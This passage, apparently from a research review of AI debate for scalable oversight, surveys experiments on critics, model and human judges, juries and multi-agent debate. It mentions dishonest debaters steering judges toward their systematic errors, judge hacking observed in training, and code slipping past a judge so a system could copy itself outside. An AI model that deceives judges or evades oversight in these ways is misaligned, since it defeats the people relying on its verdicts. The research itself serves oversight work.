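Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic recognizes correct solutions better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict whether a debater would help, because this was true of all five debaters, including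 the two that didn't help their judges.

To find out whether judges were checking, the team had Claude Opus review transcripts that ended in a correct verdict. The three judges that benefited had done their own checking in at least 91% of these debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Nobody compared a sample of Claude's labels with a human reviewer's, so the exact rates are uncertain.

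One of the programs was supposed to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. When the larger Qwen judge saw only the solution, it mostly repeated the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with *n* points can't have a total below 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out itself, tried a three-point tree that neither debater had mentioned, and found that the program returned a total of 5 when the requested total was smaller.

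In another debate, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic raised this case but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of checks in which the program handled zero through a special rule that did not exist in the code, and it rated the program correct with 99% confidence.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. A developer who only wants to label solutions could ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to models that have already been trained, since the rebuttals might still be useful during training.

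The size of the gains depended heavily on the judge. For the larger Qwen pairing, the team tried a simpler prompt with fewer instructions to distrust the proposer, and a judge as large as the debaters:

| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Each figure is debate's lead over open consultancy, in points. As the judge or its prompt improved, scores after consultancy rose while scores after debate barely changed. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing a lone proposer, and Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more robust estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the other large gains may also come partly from the prompt.

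They also warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Their two conditions either both held or both failed in every pairing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. It also can't separate either effect from that of general ability, since the pairings that benefited were the most capable ones.

### Adding mathematics

The later version tests three pairings on competition mathematics, with between 721 and 745 problems each. Scores are again macro-F1 multiplied by 100:

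| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, bringing the total to five out of eight. The gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on programming, gained 6.4 points over consultancy here. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only once a judge reaches some threshold of ability, which varies by subject.

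The column for the solution alone supports a less favorable reading. In all three rows, the judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing only the solution, by between 6.8 and 10.6 points. Much of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from avoiding the harm caused by the consultant's speeches. Only the larger Qwen judge did better after a debate than with no speeches, by 4.9 points.

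The new version also casts doubt on whether judges check what the critic tells them. The larger Qwen judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it recognized correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues now think the judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, these debates work only as well as the critic does, and a supervisor would need some other reason to trust the critic.

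Julian Michael, lead author of the study with human debaters, objected in a comment that this was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. Letting the critic agree with the proposer allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, but shows little about what happens when one side is determined to mislead the judge. The team accepted that its debates were not adversarial and said it wanted to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial debate. Every critic also came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may share blind spots.

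### Choosing the tasks

In an earlier study, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, even though the judge could see everything. The worst results came from programming debates between two proposers, each with its own solution. The judge, GPT-5-nano, endorsed 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw the programs without any speeches. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge assumed that one of two confident debaters had to be right.

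The later paper instead attributes this to faulty problems and tests. One problem asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten days and the judge accepted them, so its sensible verdict counted as a mistake. Faulty tests distort debate more than consultancy, because a critic can truthfully say that a good program will fail the test. An automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 problems in the original collection, and the team moved its main experiments to other tasks.

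Mathematics has a related problem. A model can reach the right number through a flawed argument, and a judge who notices the flaw and rejects the solution gets no credit. Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out of their paper for this reason. They corrected many of the answers in one of the three collections before adding it to the later version, but correcting the answers doesn't help when a model reaches the right one through flawed reasoning.

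The tasks must also be hard enough that the debaters sometimes get them wrong. On the programming problems in the February study, both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of rounds, so the judge had few errors to catch. On the puzzles, which came from an older ARC-AGI set, both were right only 44% of the time. Debate beat consultancy only once, on these puzzles, by 80.1% to 75.0%, when debaters submitted the best of four drafts of each speech.

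A judge that has memorized the source text can lose its information disadvantage. The QuALITY stories that Michael and colleagues used are in the public domain, and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This didn't matter when GPT-4 was a debater, because debaters read the story anyway, but a model acting as the judge might remember the hidden text. The human judges showed little sign of prior knowledge, as their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

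### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Even with sound tasks, a judge can score well just by trusting a capable open consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the extreme case OpenTrust, a protocol with no oversight in which the judge always believes the answer the model picks.

Their benchmark measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run each question twice, with the model defending the right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the other. The agent score difference is

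ASD = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>,

where *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability the judge gives the right answer after hearing the model argue for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the model argue for that one. The two don't have to add up to one, since they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, a small reward for honesty. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes both completely.

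In a simultaneous debate between identical models, both runs produce the same transcript, so the measure reduces to a version of judge accuracy. For consultancy, the measure differs from judge accuracy, and experimenters don't have to guess how often a consultant would choose to lie.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the benchmark on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debaters and consultants were two Claude 3.5 models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The team replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, to avoid infinite values. With Brier scores, the difference ranges from −2 to 2.

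| Protocol | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

In the second row, a model would score best by arguing for whatever the judge already believed. Debate's lead over this baseline looks modest when converted back into probabilities. If the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to one, it assigned the right answer an average probability of about 81% by itself and 84–86% after a debate. Neither extra turns nor the choice between simultaneous and sequential speeches made a significant difference.

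The low scores for consultancy are more surprising. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that a judge who can question a consultant is easier to manipulate than one who reads a single argument. But they told the consultants that their "sole goal" was to convince the judge and gave the models in the debate and single-argument conditions different instructions, so the judge's questions may not be the only cause.

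They also report that debate rewarded honesty more when the debaters were more capable, and read this as a sign that debate could keep working as models improve. Part of this result follows from how they measured capability, which was the score a model could expect if it leaned towards whichever answer earned the higher score. In a simultaneous debate, once the judge favors the right answer, both this measure and the reward for honesty rise with the judge's confidence, so a correlation between them is weaker evidence than one between accuracy and an independent rating of the debaters.

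The benchmark relies on models prompted to lie, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie better. Average scores can also hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might be enough for a system to copy itself to the outside.

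## Who judges, and how judgments are scored

A judge can get a good accuracy score by accepting every answer, as long as most of the answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts all 100 answers agrees with the ground truth 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%, even though it missed all 20 mistakes.

### Counting two kinds of error

Most measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. With *N* answers in total,

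accuracy = (TP + TN) / *N*

F1<sub>correct</sub> = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1<sub>wrong</sub> = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1<sub>correct</sub> + F1<sub>wrong</sub>) / 2

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth. For the judge who accepts everything, F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, on correct answers and zero on wrong ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.44. The Matthews formula gives 0/0, which counts as zero by convention. Two other judges of the same 100 answers make a useful comparison:

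| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers, rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones | 80% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The last judge and the one who accepts everything have the same accuracy but different macro-F1 scores. However, a useless judge's macro-F1 depends on the share of answers that are correct, so a score of 0.6 may be good on one dataset and poor on another. The Matthews coefficient is zero for a useless judge regardless of that share.

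A single error rate still combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model pairing and protocol that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong solutions that it accepted. Reading a full debate instead of only the critic's first assessment made their smaller Qwen judge more lenient but barely changed its overall error rate. The judge erred in 22.4% of cases after the full debate and 22.6% after the first assessment alone, but it accepted a wrong solution in 14.9% of cases after the full debate and 11.1% after the first assessment.

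Many experiments also ask judges how confident they are. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the judge's confidence in its verdict and *y* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always reports 50% scores 0.25. All these measures need an answer key, which ethical questions usually lack.

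### People who already have an opinion

The human judges in the hidden-story experiments began with almost no idea of the answer. Real supervisors often have an opinion before anyone argues with them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant for three rounds, and judges could question them. The baseline was assigned consultancy, and there were 448 sessions of each protocol:

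| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues stress that its lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points against 4.7 for skeptics. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, and the evidence that the two groups respond differently is weak (p = 0.13). The groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic poorly predicted whether they would be wrong about a particular claim.

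Consultants often changed judges' minds. Judges who started out right ended up wrong in about half of the sessions where the consultant argued for a falsehood, and judges who started out wrong ended up right in 75% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth. Consultants were therefore somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the truth, even without an opponent in the session. These figures suggest that judges tended to defer to consultants, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a consultant frequently triggers resistance.

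Judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, were clearly better after debate (0.231) than after consultancy (0.335). Reporting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score but better than the consultancy score.

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a general belief would lead to specific mistakes. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. For example, someone who thinks that no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed will probably also believe the false statement that the United States merely funded exploratory research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned such flights, constraining an existing market. The team wrote the statements without having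 a specialist check them.

Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, then between two specific ones. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words and had to keep each side's arguments consistent with the general belief behind them. The experiments collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, two of which added a group discussion. Unlike participants in the COVID-19 study, each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

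| Condition | People | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. After a debate, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. After consultancy, 16 moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it. Confidence rose by 16 points in consultancy, more than in debate, although accuracy did not rise.

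The gain from debate is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it started from a low base. Getting 53 answers right out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the samples are too small to show that the two final scores differ. Most of the gain came from people who held the false general belief, who still got most questions wrong after improving from 20.0% to 44.4%.

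The last row of the table doesn't establish Carro and colleagues' further conclusion that the benefit transfers to related claims. These participants answered a different question after the debate, so the test compares their final accuracy with chance, and 58.4% is not significantly above it. Carro and colleagues also note that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debate condition, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the transfer could be complete or largely absent.

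A more useful result for a developer is that confident verdicts were more often right. People who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence raised this to 75.0% but discarded almost three-quarters of the verdicts.

### Models as judges

Most debate experiments use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates, but the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. To create misinformed judges, the team added an instruction to hold either the true or the false general belief. Each instruction was used for half of the judgments, which is why accuracy in the right-hand column starts near 50%.

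| Judge | No belief assigned, before → after debate | Belief assigned, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% (p = 0.068) | 52.3% → 50.8% (p = 1.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% (p = 0.044) | 51.5% → 52.5% (p = 1.0) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% (p = 1.0) | 53.8% → 60.9% (p = 0.022) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% (p = 0.16) | 52.5% → 53.8% (p = 1.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% (p = 1.0) | 50.3% → 60.1% (p < 0.001) |

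The other three judges were small open-source models. With no belief assigned, all three got worse after a debate, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

The paper's title claims that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate. This is a little strong, since the table shows three significant gains and no significant loss, but it is fair for Claude Sonnet 4, the only one of these judges that the team also tested with consultancy. When the team told Claude to hold the false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after. Consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21% when it had been told to hold the false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when it had been told to hold the true one. It seems that Claude moved towards whatever the single speaker in consultancy argued, while a debate gave it material to defend the belief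 it had been told to hold.

An assigned belief is also an imperfect substitute for a real one. Each model had to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some results may reflect how each model handled this conflict. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Their human judges lacked the facts and their models mostly had them, so the difference between human and model results partly reflects what the judges already knew.

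Rahman and colleagues got a more favorable result with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched the age, politics, beliefs and other characteristics of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human participants scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues see the personas as a promising way to supervise advanced models.

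However, the personas did not make the model a good substitute for the people it imitated. In debates, the model agreed with the matching person's verdict 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges as accurate as the model and the people would agree on roughly 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated. An experimenter studying which arguments mislead people would therefore still need human judges.

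### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Deferring to the consultant is a poor strategy in assigned consultancy, but someone supervising a real system may know that the system is usually right, and so may stop checking it. In *Confirmation Bias*, a study led from Modulo Research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people who could talk to a model had done better than people alone or the model alone.

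On exam questions, participants who answered correctly had taken fewer turns with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and they did best when they asked it nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows 30 answers out of 100 and the model gets 70% of any set right, this strategy scores 30 + 49 = 79, compared with 70 for the model alone, without anyone catching an error by examining an argument. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The difference in turns could also arise because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations. The pattern was absent on QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the stories and could not have known the answers.

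Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. People who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Over several weeks, each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and researched it online. GPT-4 also guided half of them with questions whose answers could reveal whether its argument was accurate. This guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even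 when they were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues did not test debate with several turns, and they say that their null results reveal little about oversight methods in general. But the results support Roger's case for using open consultancy as a baseline.

### Juries

A supervisor's mistakes can be random or systematic. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Asking the judge the same question enough times deals with random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the judge's most likely answer is wrong.

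In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that a judge's systematic errors make debate exploitable, because debaters can steer the argument towards whatever the judge tends to get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, his 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata also argues that a dishonest debater could win because of such errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Winning this way would be a form of judge hacking, which researchers have since seen in training.

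In his talk, Voudouris called a jury a partial remedy, because it works only if the jurors make different mistakes. If each juror is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 87% with seven. But a dishonest debater would look for claims that trigger a bias the jurors share. If each juror is right only 40% of the time on such a claim, the majority is right 35% of the time with three jurors and 29% with seven, so a larger jury does worse.

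Even without an opponent looking for weaknesses, correlated errors limit what voting can do. *SLMJury (2026)*, a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's average error as

(1/*K*) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ],

where *K* is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, five judges cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.95, it falls by only 4%. The best of ten three-judge panels in the study was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

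Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations that high when they asked the same model for several separate votes on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. For the Qwen3 judges, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97. For the smallest of these judges, a single vote was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2%. Panels that mixed models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

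Carro and colleagues tested juries of people as well as juries of models. To test voting, they grouped people who had already judged the same debate into 72 panels of three. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individually, the people available for these panels were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so a simple majority vote added only about four points.

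Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When each person instead discussed the case with two language models that argued opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change in accuracy was significant.

The model juries had three or seven members. Each member was assigned either the true or the false belief, and one side had a majority of one. Voting did not significantly help panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, and requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-member panels of this kind, a lone judge with the true belief gave up a correct answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief moved to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. This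 difference may be noise, but the pressure to conform was clear, since judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority.

Mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models. The team did not try voting with mixed panels.

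Copies of one model can sometimes help one another. *Reasoning Jury (2026)* had panels look for faulty steps in written reasoning. After deliberating, three samples from a single model did much better than any of them alone, mainly because they found more of the errors. The task may explain the difference from Carro's result. A juror who spots a faulty step can point to it for the others to check, whereas someone with a hunch about the history of supersonic flight has less to show.

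None of these experiments tests the attack that Voudouris described. The debaters in Carro's experiments argued for fixed statements and could not search for a claim that a particular jury would get wrong, so the results show average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy.

### Verdicts that software cannot read

A model judge replies in text, which a program called a parser converts into a verdict. The parser needs a rule for what to record when the judge rambles or uses the wrong format. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues reported how such a rule had undermined one of their experiments.

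In one experiment, two judges each chose the better of two responses, A or B, and exchanged rebuttals for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 model was paired with a much stronger one, GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But the researchers' program recorded an unreadable verdict as a vote for A in the first round, and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. They had saved neither the judges' full replies nor a record of which ones the program had failed to read, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from discussion.

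Counting unreadable replies as votes for A, the first response listed, can produce a large false gain. Suppose a judge picks the right response 80% of the time, but 40% of its first-round replies are unreadable. If A is the right response half the time, the recorded accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If all its later replies are readable, the recorded accuracy rises to 80%, and debate appears to have added 12 points although none of the judge's choices changed. If A were always the right response, every unreadable reply would count as correct, and the recorded accuracy would instead fall from 88% to 80%.

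Even readable verdicts may depend on irrelevant features. Reversing the order of the responses changed 32.0% of the verdicts of the smallest Qwen3 judge and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model. Yang and colleagues recommend that experimenters swap the order, save every raw reply and intermediate vote, and report how often the parser failed and what it did when it failed. For juries, they also recommend reporting how correlated the judges' errors are, along with the number of judges.

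Fallback rules keep a single bad reply from stopping a long experiment, but they can affect what the experiment measures. In *Reasoning Jury*, a juror's contribution goes through unchecked if the component that checks it fails. If the program can't extract a verdict from the deliberation, it uses the votes that the jurors cast beforehand, so a result recorded as the outcome of deliberation may reflect only those earlier votes.

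## How many agents and how many rounds

Adding agents or rounds to a multi-agent debate, where models discuss a question as equals, is meant to improve the answers. It also quickly increases the compute needed, and long discussions can make the answers worse.

### The procedure and its settings

Most versions follow the procedure that Du and colleagues used in 2023:

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question separately.
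2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.
5. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

Anyone who runs a debate has to choose the number of agents and rounds, a stopping rule, the speaking order, and what each agent sees. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, had all agents speak at once and read only the previous round. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had them speak one after another and read everything said so far. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, also had agents speak in turn but limited their memory to two rounds. When agents speak in turn, only the first speaker answers without hearing anyone else.

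Liu and colleagues start counting rounds at the first revision, so each agent speaks twice in what they call one round of debate.

### What agents and rounds cost

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose *n* agents speak simultaneously in each of *r* rounds, every speech is *L* tokens long, and each agent rereads all speeches from earlier rounds, including its own. By round *k* there are *n*(*k* − 1) earlier speeches, so each agent reads *n*(*k* − 1)*L* tokens and the group reads *n* times that. Over the whole debate the group reads

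*n*<sup>2</sup>*L* · [0 + 1 + … + (*r* − 1)] = *n*<sup>2</sup>*L* · *r*(*r* − 1)/2

tokens of earlier speeches. With three agents, three rounds and 200 tokens per speech, this is 9 × 200 × 3 = 5,400. Six agents read 21,600, four times as many, although they write only twice as many (3,600 instead of 1,800). If agents speak in turn, they also read the earlier speeches of the current round, which brings the total for three agents to 7,200.

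Showing agents only the previous round reduces the total to *n*<sup>2</sup>*L*(*r* − 1). This matters most in long debates. Over ten rounds, three agents would read 16,200 tokens instead of 81,000. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes another way to reduce the total, in which agents debate in small groups and pass only summaries to the other groups.

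Speeches are often much longer than 200 tokens. In *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), six agents each spoke once on mathematics problems and together wrote about 33,800 tokens per question. A debate can also exceed the model's input limit. When Liu and colleagues went from five agents to seven, they had to lower the maximum response length to make the debate fit, and some responses were cut off. Accuracy after debate fell from 57.7% to 57.1% for one of their debate-trained models and rose from 35.8% to 36.9% for a smaller one.

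### Experiments that vary the counts

Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of agents and the number of rounds separately, using copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The agents answered StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers tried every number of rounds from one to ten with three agents, and every number of agents from one to ten with three rounds. In straight-line fits to the results, performance rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds.

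Accuracy rises abruptly between the ninth and tenth rounds, which the fit does not show. To test whether an extra round could improve the outcome, the team showed agents the final answer and asked if they wanted to change it. This did not improve accuracy on any of the four question sets, and on the two reasoning sets it made about 3% of the challenged answers worse. The team ran each setting only three times, so the slopes are weak evidence, and the jump at round ten may be noise.

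Results on legal questions went in the same direction. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked copies of Qwen3-8B whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code supported a given statement. They tried two to five agents and one to five rounds. Accuracy rose modestly with more agents and fell with more rounds. As in the StrategyQA experiment, agents saw only the two most recent rounds, so neither study shows how a long debate goes when agents can reread the early rounds.

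One of the legal debates shows how discussion can do harm. Three agents were judging the statement that someone who holds property as security for a debt pays the property's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly said that the law supported it. In the second round, one agent objected that the article in front of them did not mention contracts. The other two agreed, and the group switched to the wrong answer.

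A pilot by Xu and colleagues suggests the opposite. On 50 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the majority answer improved mostly between the first and fourth rounds, and little after that. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, whereas the other two studies used models of equal strength. The weak pair can outvote the strong model in the first round, so part of the gain may come from the weak agents gradually adopting its answers.

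Pulici and colleagues also saw gains from more rounds, using a small model they had trained for the purpose. Three copies answered a problem, and three others, trained as critics, read the answers and wrote their own. Accuracy was 36.7% without critics, 41.9% after one round of criticism and 43.3% after two. These figures are averages over the individual agents, which makes them hard to compare with the accuracy of a majority vote. If two of three agents are right and the third copies them, the average rises from 67% to 100%, but a majority vote would already have been right.

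Tillmann's review found no agreement on the best number of agents or rounds. Accuracy peaked after two rounds in one study and after about four in others, and Du and colleagues saw it level off around four. Several teams found that three or four agents worked best, but Du and colleagues saw gains with up to seven and another team with up to twenty. Many of these papers reported no standard errors and stopped at three or four rounds. Most of the extra discussion changed nothing in a study by Becker and colleagues that Tillmann cites, where about 0.5% of discussions improved on the first draft and 0.8% made it worse.

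### Why the gains shrink

Choi and colleagues offered an explanation in *Debate or Vote* (2025) with a simple model of an agent's beliefs. The agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads an answer, it adds weight to that answer.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from other agents, and each adds a weight of 1 to the answer it supports. If those agents are also right 60% of the time, on average three of the five support the right answer and two support the wrong one. The agent now has 9 out of 15 on the right answer, which is still 60%. Any one debate may make the agent more or less accurate, but its average accuracy stays the same (a process like this is called a martingale). The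 group may still do better than a single agent, but only because it votes, and it could have voted before the discussion.

The agents in this model count answers without checking them. Liu and colleagues extended it by letting each agent also examine the arguments and add weight according to what it finds. Let *m* be the total weight that this criticism adds, *b* the average part of it that goes to the right answer, and *p* the agent's current chance of being right. The advantage from criticism is

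δ = *b* − *mp*,

and one round changes the agent's chance of being right by an average of

δ / (*S* + *m* + *wn*),

where *S* is the agent's total weight before the round, *n* is the number of answers it reads and *w* is the weight each of them adds. In the example, suppose that criticism adds 2 units and that 1.8 of them go to the right answer. Then δ is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the agent's accuracy rises by 0.6/17, or about 3.5 points. If δ stays the same, the next two rounds add 2.5 and 1.9 points, because each new argument has to compete with a larger total. If the agents' criticism is misleading, δ is negative and accuracy falls, as in the debate about management costs.

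Discussion also weakens the final vote. Agents who have read the same speeches tend to make the same mistakes, which limits a debating group in the same way that it limits a jury. If ρ is the correlation between agents' answers, *N* agents are worth roughly

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 and ten are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than two. Together, the two effects predict that accuracy will rise in the early rounds and then level off or decline.

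The result that discussion changes nothing on average holds only if an agent's peers are on average as accurate as it is. A weak agent can improve just by copying a strong one's answer, which may be why the mixed groups of Xu and colleagues kept gaining for longer. The theory also doesn't specify how large δ is for a real model, since δ covers everything useful that an agent does with an argument. In the arithmetic test of Du and colleagues, debate beat a simple vote by 12.8 points, which under this theory would require quite good criticism.

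Liu and colleagues tried to increase δ by training. They gave a model two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with different answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer after reading both. They then compared five copies of this model with five copies that had received only ordinary training on mathematics:

| Model | Ordinary training: vote on first answers → vote after one revision | Debate training: vote on first answers → vote after one revision |
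|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
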